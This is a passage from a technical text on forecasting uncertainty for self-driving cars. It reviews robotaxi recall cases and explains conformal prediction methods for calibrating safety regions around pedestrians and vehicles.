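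Cruise updated its software two days after the collision and later filed a recall covering the 300 cars that had been running the affected version. The company said the error would not recur after the update, but it described the repair only as a new software release that improved performance near articulated vehicles.

Waymo's error involved an even more unusual object, a pickup being towed backwards. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling the pickup straight along a central turning lane. The pickup sat at an angle and stuck out into the next lane, where a Waymo car was approaching from behind. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the front left of the car touched the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous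 software* (2024) adds that neither car had passengers and that the damage was minor.

Waymo attributes the wrong forecast to the persistent mismatch between the two vehicles' orientations. It does not say which path the software predicted. Vehicles normally travel roughly along the line in which they point, so the software may have expected the pickup to leave the lane, but this is a guess. The second contact shows one danger of running the same software across a fleet. A second car can make the same mistake as the first in the same situation, so it is not an independent check.

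Waymo began installing an update nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall, filed that February, covered 444 vehicles. As with Cruise, the public description of the repair does not include how the forecasts changed.

### A driver who might go or stop

A crash in 2025 comes closer to the case of two distinct futures. On 8 April, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, hit a passenger car in Las Vegas that had been approaching the robotaxi's lane from the side. Nobody was hurt. In a statement that Fox Business quoted in *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, Zoox said the robotaxi slowed down and steered right because it predicted that the car would keep going, but the car stopped.

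Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes such collisions to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car creeping out of a driveway will continue into the lane. This is the clearest description of early commitment in any of the recall filings. Zoox found the problem only above 40 mph. A likely reason is that a slower car has more room to correct a mistake, since stopping at 7 m/s² takes about 23 m from 40 mph but only 9 m from 25 mph. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after updating their software.

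A car that represents both futures still has to decide what to do. In June 2022, another Cruise car was turning left across traffic as an oncoming car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the other driver would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so it braked hard. The driver instead went straight and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

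Cruise maintains that its software had to choose between two risks and picked the one less likely to cause a serious collision. If so, the car may have crashed even though its software represented both futures, because stopping was safe in only one of them. The police assigned most of the fault to the speeding driver. Cruise concluded that its next software release would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision.

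### Testing a wider forecast

The Tempe timeline is detailed enough to trace how committing to one label left the car with fewer metres in which to brake. Few crashes have a public record this detailed. As of April 2026, NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed only two completed investigations of developmental automated driving systems, one of the Tempe crash and one of a low-speed shuttle. The manufacturers write the recall filings themselves and describe the error in a few sentences.

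The internal forecasts of the 2023 systems are not public. Cruise's software may have given no probability to the bus stopping, in which case a wider forecast could help. It may instead have given stopping a 20% probability while the planner acted only on the most likely path. The forecast would then have been wide enough already, and the planner would have needed fixing.

None of these investigations tested whether forecasting a wider range of futures would have prevented the crash. To test this, engineers would have to replay the recorded sensor data and change only that range, keeping detection, planning and braking the same. They would also have to replay many ordinary trips, because a car that prepares for more futures will brake more often for things that don't happen.

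Crash reports leave out the unnecessary braking that a wider forecast can cause. Cruise counted one crash of the 2022 type in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. If a wider forecast had prevented that crash but caused unnecessary hard braking in 1% of turns, the cars would have braked this way more than 1,200 times to avoid one collision. Some of those stops could also cause crashes, so the width of the forecast has to be calibrated, as "Prediction regions for pedestrians and vehicles" explains.

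## Prediction regions for pedestrians and vehicles

Conformal prediction, which the household robot used to narrow a short list of options, also works for continuous quantities such as a pedestrian's future position. It produces a region of the road that should contain the pedestrian in a chosen fraction of cases, and the planner keeps the car out of that region.

### A ball around every predicted position

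Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, combined a forecaster, calibrated regions and a planner, and proved a safety guarantee for the result. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on recorded movements to predict where each pedestrian will be at each future step. They used a social LSTM, a recurrent network that shares information between pedestrians.
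2. On separate recordings, measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions. If there are several pedestrians, keep the largest distance.
3. Use the conformal quantile of these distances as the radius of a ball around each predicted position.
4. While driving, find the cheapest plan that keeps a safe distance from every ball.
5. Carry out the first action of the plan, observe the pedestrians again and repeat.

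The proof uses only the balls for one step ahead, because the car replans before it takes the next step. The balls for later steps help the car avoid positions from which no safe plan exists. The proof assumes that the planner always finds a plan, but large balls can make this impossible. Roboticists call the resulting standstill the freezing robot problem.

A trip has many steps, and one failure is enough for a collision. If each of T balls fails with probability d, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as T·d, so Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted failure rate by T. For a 5% limit over 20 steps, each ball may fail only 0.25% of the time. With 2,000 calibration recordings, the radius is the 1,996th smallest error. With fewer than 399, the radius would have to be infinite.

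In a simulation with three pedestrians, the balls contained all of them at all 20 steps in 498 of 500 test runs, or 99.6% against a target of 95%. The correction is cautious because failures overlap. Someone who turns unexpectedly, for example, may be outside several balls in a row. About 4.9% of runs would contain at least one failure if failures were independent, but only 0.25% would if they always coincided. Replanning also helped, lowering the average objective value of the robot's route to 367, from 414 when it followed the first plan to the end.

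In the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and broke the distance rule in one of 100 runs. This is within the 5% limit, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.4%. The proof does not cover the experiment exactly. Lindemann and colleagues calibrated for 30 decisions because they had only 1,500 recordings, but each run had 60, so the same argument limits failures over a full run to 10%. They also used the smallest of several calibrated radii and let the planner relax its constraints when necessary.

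Later methods avoid dividing the failure rate by giving each recording a single score, its largest error over all steps:

R = max over steps τ of ‖actual position − predicted position‖ / σ_τ.

Here σ_τ is a typical error at step τ, estimated from separate data. If C is the conformal quantile of R, the ball at step τ has radius C·σ_τ, and the balls contain the true positions at all steps simultaneously with the chosen probability. A 95% guarantee needs only 19 recordings, although so few would give a very unreliable radius. Without σ_τ, the large errors at later steps would also enlarge the balls at earlier steps. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) also take the maximum over every pedestrian and every planning time.

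### Two swerves and one interval

A ball works well when errors scatter around one prediction. Suppose instead that the swerve numbers describe another vehicle, which will soon be about 2 m to the left or 2 m to the right of the road's centre. Both sides are equally likely, and the standard deviation on each side is 0.2 m. These three scores all give 90% coverage:

| Score | 90% region | Total length |
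|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean, 0 m | −2.26 m to +2.26 m | 4.5 m |
| Distance from one swerve, +2 m | −2.17 m to +6.17 m | 8.3 m |
| Distance from the nearer swerve | −2.33 m to −1.67 m and +1.67 m to +2.33 m | 1.3 m |

The first region blocks the whole space between the swerves, including the middle, where the other vehicle almost never goes. The second is even longer, because a forecaster that predicts only one side is wrong by about 4 m half the time and calibration has to extend the interval that far in both directions. The third region leaves 3.3 m free in the middle.

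The conformal guarantee holds for any score fixed before calibration, so a region can satisfy it and still be useless for planning. When a forecast averages or drops modes, calibration corrects the coverage, but it can make the region so large that the car has no path around it.

### Densities, samples and fitted shapes

The third score requires knowing in advance where the modes are. One alternative is to estimate the probability density at each position and keep every position whose density exceeds a calibrated threshold. For the two swerves, this gives nearly the same pair of intervals. In *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates* (2023), Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues object that such regions can have any shape and often have no simple formula, which makes them hard to use in a planner that must respond in a fraction of a second.

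In *Highest Probability Density Conformal Regions*, Sampson and Chan (2025) assume that errors have the same distribution everywhere apart from changes in centre and width, so they need to estimate only one density. They then calibrate the ends of each interval separately. In one of their examples, the first interval runs from the 2nd to the 45th percentile of the errors and the second from the 50th to the 97th, so the intervals contain 43% and 47% of outcomes, or 90% in total. The coverage guarantee holds even if the assumption is wrong, but the regions may be in the wrong places. For example, a vehicle on a straight road would get the same two modes as one at a junction.

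Another approach draws several forecasts from a generative model, scores the actual position by its distance from the nearest draw, and puts a ball around each draw. Too few draws can make the balls large. If the other vehicle goes left 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that none of five draws goes left, so the vehicle ends up on a side with no draws in about 5.9% of cases. A 90% region can leave these cases out, but a 95% region has to cover some of them, so its radius jumps to about 3.5 m. With 20 draws, the share of such cases falls to about 1.2% and the balls stay small.

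Tumu and colleagues find the modes in the forecaster's past errors and fit a simple shape to each:

1. Estimate the density of the errors in one half of the calibration data, and keep the densest parts until they hold 90% of the probability.
2. Group these parts into clusters. The algorithm chooses the number of clusters.
3. Fit the smallest ellipse, box or convex hull that contains each cluster.
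4. Score each error in the other half by how far it lies outside the nearest shape, after putting the shapes on a common scale.
5. Use the conformal quantile of these scores to enlarge or shrink all the shapes.

The planner then keeps the car outside a few convex shapes. The test used a simulated vehicle that reached an intersection and went straight, left or right with equal probability. The forecaster predicted the vehicle's path by holding its speed and rate of turn constant. Five seconds ahead, the separate regions covered less area than a single circle with the same 90% coverage, by 68.9% with convex hulls, 66.9% with ellipses and 59.4% with boxes. For five time steps together, the regions were 68.2% smaller than those of an earlier method based on the largest error. Computing them took 28 seconds but can be done before the car drives, and checking positions against them took 0.008 seconds.

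In a second test, on the altitude and pitch of a simulated fighter jet, the reduction was 31.7% to 60.9%. Tumu and colleagues attribute part of this to the two quantities having different units, since a circle treats both alike, so separate modes do not explain the whole gain. The intersection test also suited the method because every vehicle was in the same situation. The shapes come from errors pooled over the calibration data and do not adapt to the scene, so in mixed traffic a car in a lane with no exit would still get a region for turning left.

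### A union of boxes that depends on the scene

Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, train a network to output separate regions for each scene. A zonotope is a symmetrical shape built by adding line segments to a centre. Their network describes a trajectory as

z = c + G_b·β + G_d·α + G_s·ν.

Here c is the centre. Each entry of β is −1 or +1 and selects a mode, so n entries give up to 2ⁿ modes. Each entry of α lies between −1 and +1 and describes a bounded drift, and ν is Gaussian noise. The network outputs c and the matrices G_b, G_d and G_s. For the two swerves, it would output c = 0, G_b = 2, G_d = 0 and G_s = 0.2.

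To calibrate, Zhang and Alanwar measure how far the actual trajectory lies beyond the bounded drift of each mode, in units of noise and at the worst coordinate, and keep the smallest result. The prediction region is a union of boxes, one for each mode. They compared it with a single box and with a union of regions from a Gaussian mixture network, using pedestrian recordings from five places and vehicle recordings from Argoverse 2. A region covered 12 future positions with two coordinates each, so it had 24 dimensions. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of its volume, which means that a difference of 1 is a factor of 10:

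| Scene | One box | Mixture union | Zonotope union |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 22.0 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
| HOTEL | 15.5 | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| UNIV | 13.6 | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| ZARA1 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| ZARA2 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 3.7 |
| Argoverse 2 | 37.8 | 35.4 | 21.5 |

The differences in volume look enormous because differences in side length multiply over 24 dimensions. Averaged over the pedestrian scenes, the zonotope union was 5.5 orders of magnitude smaller in volume than the single box, which corresponds to sides about 1.7 times shorter. On Argoverse 2, the sides were about 4.8 times shorter. Planning depends on how much road is blocked at each moment, so side length is a better guide to the practical gain than volume.

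In the HOTEL scene, the mixture's region was 3.5 orders of magnitude smaller than the zonotope's. Part of the difference comes from lower coverage, since the mixture's region contained 84.6% of trajectories and the zonotope's 93.0%, against a target of 90%. If errors were independent and Gaussian, the coverage gap would explain only about one of the 3.5 orders, so the mixture probably fitted this scene better. This may be because the components of a mixture can have different widths, whereas all modes of the zonotope share the same drift and noise. If a pedestrian may either stand still or keep walking, the region should be narrow for the first mode and wide for the second.

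Smaller regions did not always lead to better decisions. Zhang and Alanwar ran a collision test on 39,829 vehicle recordings, with false-alarm rates near 10%. When the whole six-second path counted, they report collisions in 6.7% of cases with the zonotope and 9.7% with a two-component mixture. When each step counted separately, the mixture had the lower rate, 6.3% against 8.0%. The zonotope shares its mode and drift across all steps, which probably helps it detect persistent errors. When Zhang and Alanwar moved the trained model to a different driving dataset, its collision warnings were barely better than chance.

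### A pedestrian who reacts to the car

All these regions describe how people moved in the recordings. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions do not change how people move, which is roughly true of a cautious car. But a smaller region lets the car drive more boldly, and pedestrians may then move differently. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the region's radius determines the plan, the plan changes how people walk, and how they walk determines the correct radius.

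Their solution is to change the plan gradually. The car starts with a radius large enough to be safe, such as 2 m, and drives the resulting plan many times. The engineer calibrates a radius q on these runs, then adds an allowance for how much the next plan could change the pedestrian's path:

next radius = q + b · (largest change in the car's actions).

The constant b limits how strongly the pedestrian can respond. Suppose q is 1.2 m, b is 0.3 m for each m/s² of acceleration, and the next plan changes the acceleration by at most 1 m/s². The next radius is then 1.5 m, which is smaller than the original 2 m but still allows for the pedestrian's reaction.

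For 90% safety with 95% confidence in the calibration, the formula requires at least 150 runs of the current plan for each update. For 99% safety, it requires about 15,000. The engineer also has to know b, and the method assumes that a small change in the car's actions causes only a small change in the pedestrian's path. This assumption is doubtful where a forecast has two modes. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may wait if the car arrives slightly faster and walk if it arrives slightly slower. Their position a few seconds later then jumps by several metres, which no finite b can cover.

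The same circular dependence affects controllers that calibrate the error of their own model. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a machine must keep its position x at or above zero. Its model predicts that x changes at a rate u, the control input, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, which has the opposite sign. The calibration runs use a constant negative u, so x always rises and every run is safe. The measured model error gives a margin r, and the new controller must choose u ≥ r at the boundary to be safe according to its model. This input pushes the machine out of the safe region. The model error at the boundary is 2u, at least twice the margin, so the calibration that was correct for the old controller fails for the new one.

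Pedestrians may also behave differently for reasons unrelated to the car, such as heavier traffic or poor visibility. Rahaman and colleagues train a diffusion model to generate either movements or forecast errors for a given traffic density. The car measures the current density, generates matching calibration data and computes a radius, which it then enlarges to allow for differences between generated and real behaviour. In simulated crowds, the resulting regions contained people under several kinds of change, while the 2023 method had more violations. The guarantee holds only if the car can observe what has changed and the generated data differ from real data by no more than the allowance.

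### Adjusting the margin during the drive

Observations from a single drive arrive in sequence, and each depends on the one before, so they are not exchangeable. Adaptive conformal inference drops that requirement by updating the permitted miss rate after every step, much as ConformalDAgger adjusts its interval:

next rate = current rate + λ · (α − miss),

where α is the target, λ sets the size of the adjustment, and miss is 1 if the last region failed and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the rate and widens the next region.

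*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to a learned safety filter. A network estimates how safe the proposed action is, and the filter subtracts a margin based on how much the network has recently overestimated safety. If the result is too low, a learned backup policy takes over. In two simulated navigation tasks, this filter led to fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold. Huriot and colleagues call the method's guarantee soft because it limits how often the network's estimate is wrong by more than the margin but does not certify that the backup policy is safe.

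The guarantee is also weak over short periods. With α = 10%, a starting rate of 10% and λ = 0.01, the average miss rate after T steps can differ from the target by up to 91/T. At ten decisions per second, this bound takes about three minutes to fall below five percentage points. After 20 seconds, the average miss rate could still be as high as about 55%, and a car may pass a pedestrian in less time than that. Because the guarantee applies only to the long-run average, it also allows regions that cover the whole road at nine of every ten steps and none of it at the tenth.

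Standard updates treat a near miss and a serious collision alike. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace the miss in the formula with

miss · (1 + β · cost),

where the cost runs from 0 for no violation to 1 for the worst. With α = 10%, λ = 0.01 and β = 10, a harmless miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.009, and a miss with a cost of 0.5 lowers it by 0.059. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the long run, violations occur in at most a share α of steps and the average cost is at most α/β, here 0.01. The controller must always have an action that satisfies the widened margin, such as emergency braking.

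They tested the method on four simulated control problems without pedestrians or traffic. These are some of the results for a car that has to climb a hill:

| Method | Target α | Violations | Average cost, % of maximum | Task cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 5.98% | 0.376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 10% | 1.53% | 0.079 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 1% | 0.89% | 0.023 | −1.94 |
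| Cost-aware | 1% | 0.30% | 0.007 | −1.88 |

At the same target, the cost-aware method was much safer than the standard method, but the standard method with a 1% target beat the cost-aware method with a 10% target on all three measures. Most of the improvement on this task could therefore come from being more cautious overall, which an engineer can also achieve by lowering α. Limiting cost directly is still useful when an engineer knows how much harm is tolerable but not which miss rate would keep harm within that limit.

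### How far a new policy may depart from a safe one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, calibrate the policy itself instead of a region around a forecast. They start with a safe policy π₀, records of what happened under it, and a new policy π₁ that should perform better but may be dangerous. The controller uses a compromise between the two:

π(a | x) ∝ min(π₁(a | x), β · π₀(a | x)).

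β limits how much more often the compromise policy can take an action than the safe policy does. As β increases, the compromise goes from matching the safe policy to matching the new one.

Suppose a safe driving policy overtakes 10% of the time and waits otherwise, while the new policy overtakes 80% of the time. Overtaking breaks a safety rule in 4% of cases and waiting never does, so the two policies have risks of 0.4% and 3.2%. With β = 2, the formula gives overtaking and waiting equal weight, so the risk is 2%.

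In practice the 4% is unknown, and the controller has to estimate each compromise's risk from the safe policy's records, giving more weight to actions that the compromise would take more often than the safe policy does. Picking the boldest compromise that looks safe would favour those whose risk the data happen to understate. Prinster and colleagues therefore start with a small β, increase it until the estimated risk exceeds the target, and keep the last value that met the target. The estimate includes an allowance for one unseen case with the worst possible loss. In the overtaking example with β = 2 and 1,000 records, this adds about 0.5 percentage points, so a 2% target would require a smaller β.

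They prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β depends on a single record. If ε is large, the risk can exceed the target noticeably. The proof also uses exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so in practice the method approximates them.

This approach can account for some reactions that invalidate a forecast region. If pedestrians step back when a car overtakes, the records of past overtaking already include that response. But the approach assumes that the distribution of situations the car meets stays the same, and the car's earlier actions can change it. Treating a whole manoeuvre as one action would avoid this problem, but the probability ratios for the individual decisions then multiply. Ten decisions that are each twice as likely under the new policy give a ratio of 1,024. The method also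 requires the probability of each action under both policies, which favours Gaussian mixture policies over diffusion policies and rules out deterministic policies.

Prinster and colleagues did not test their method on a moving robot or vehicle. In one experiment, a program chose which examples to label for three prediction tasks, and the method kept the share of forbidden choices at the 20% target. In another, a small language model designed sequences of symbols as a stand-in for designing molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Limits above 60% on that share slightly improved the final designs, because the model wasted fewer attempts. An infeasible molecule wastes only one evaluation, so these results give little evidence about limits of 1% or less, where each violation could injure someone.

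### The rare crossing that an average leaves out

Like KnowNo's guarantee, those of Conformal Policy Control and the basic prediction regions are averages over situations. Minimizing a region's size can concentrate its misses in the rare mode. Suppose 95% of pedestrians at some spot stay on the pavement and 5% step into the road, with equal scatter around each path. The smallest region with 90% coverage contains about 95% of those who stay and none of those who step into the road, so it meets its target while missing every pedestrian the car could hit. Such a region could omit movements like that of the woman in Tempe, who was crossing away from a crosswalk.

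Scoring by distance from the nearer path would keep both modes in this example, because the score does not depend on how common each path is, but the region would be about 1.7 times as large. This works only if the forecaster outputs the crossing path, and the region can still miss many crossings if they scatter more widely than ordinary walking.

Calibrating each mode separately gives a guarantee for each. One threshold comes only from recordings of pedestrians who crossed, and another only from recordings of those who stayed. The car avoids both resulting regions, so it does not need to know in advance what the pedestrian will do. But a 99.9% guarantee for crossings requires at least 999 recorded crossings. If only one pedestrian in 20 crosses, that means recording about 20,000 pedestrians at similar places.
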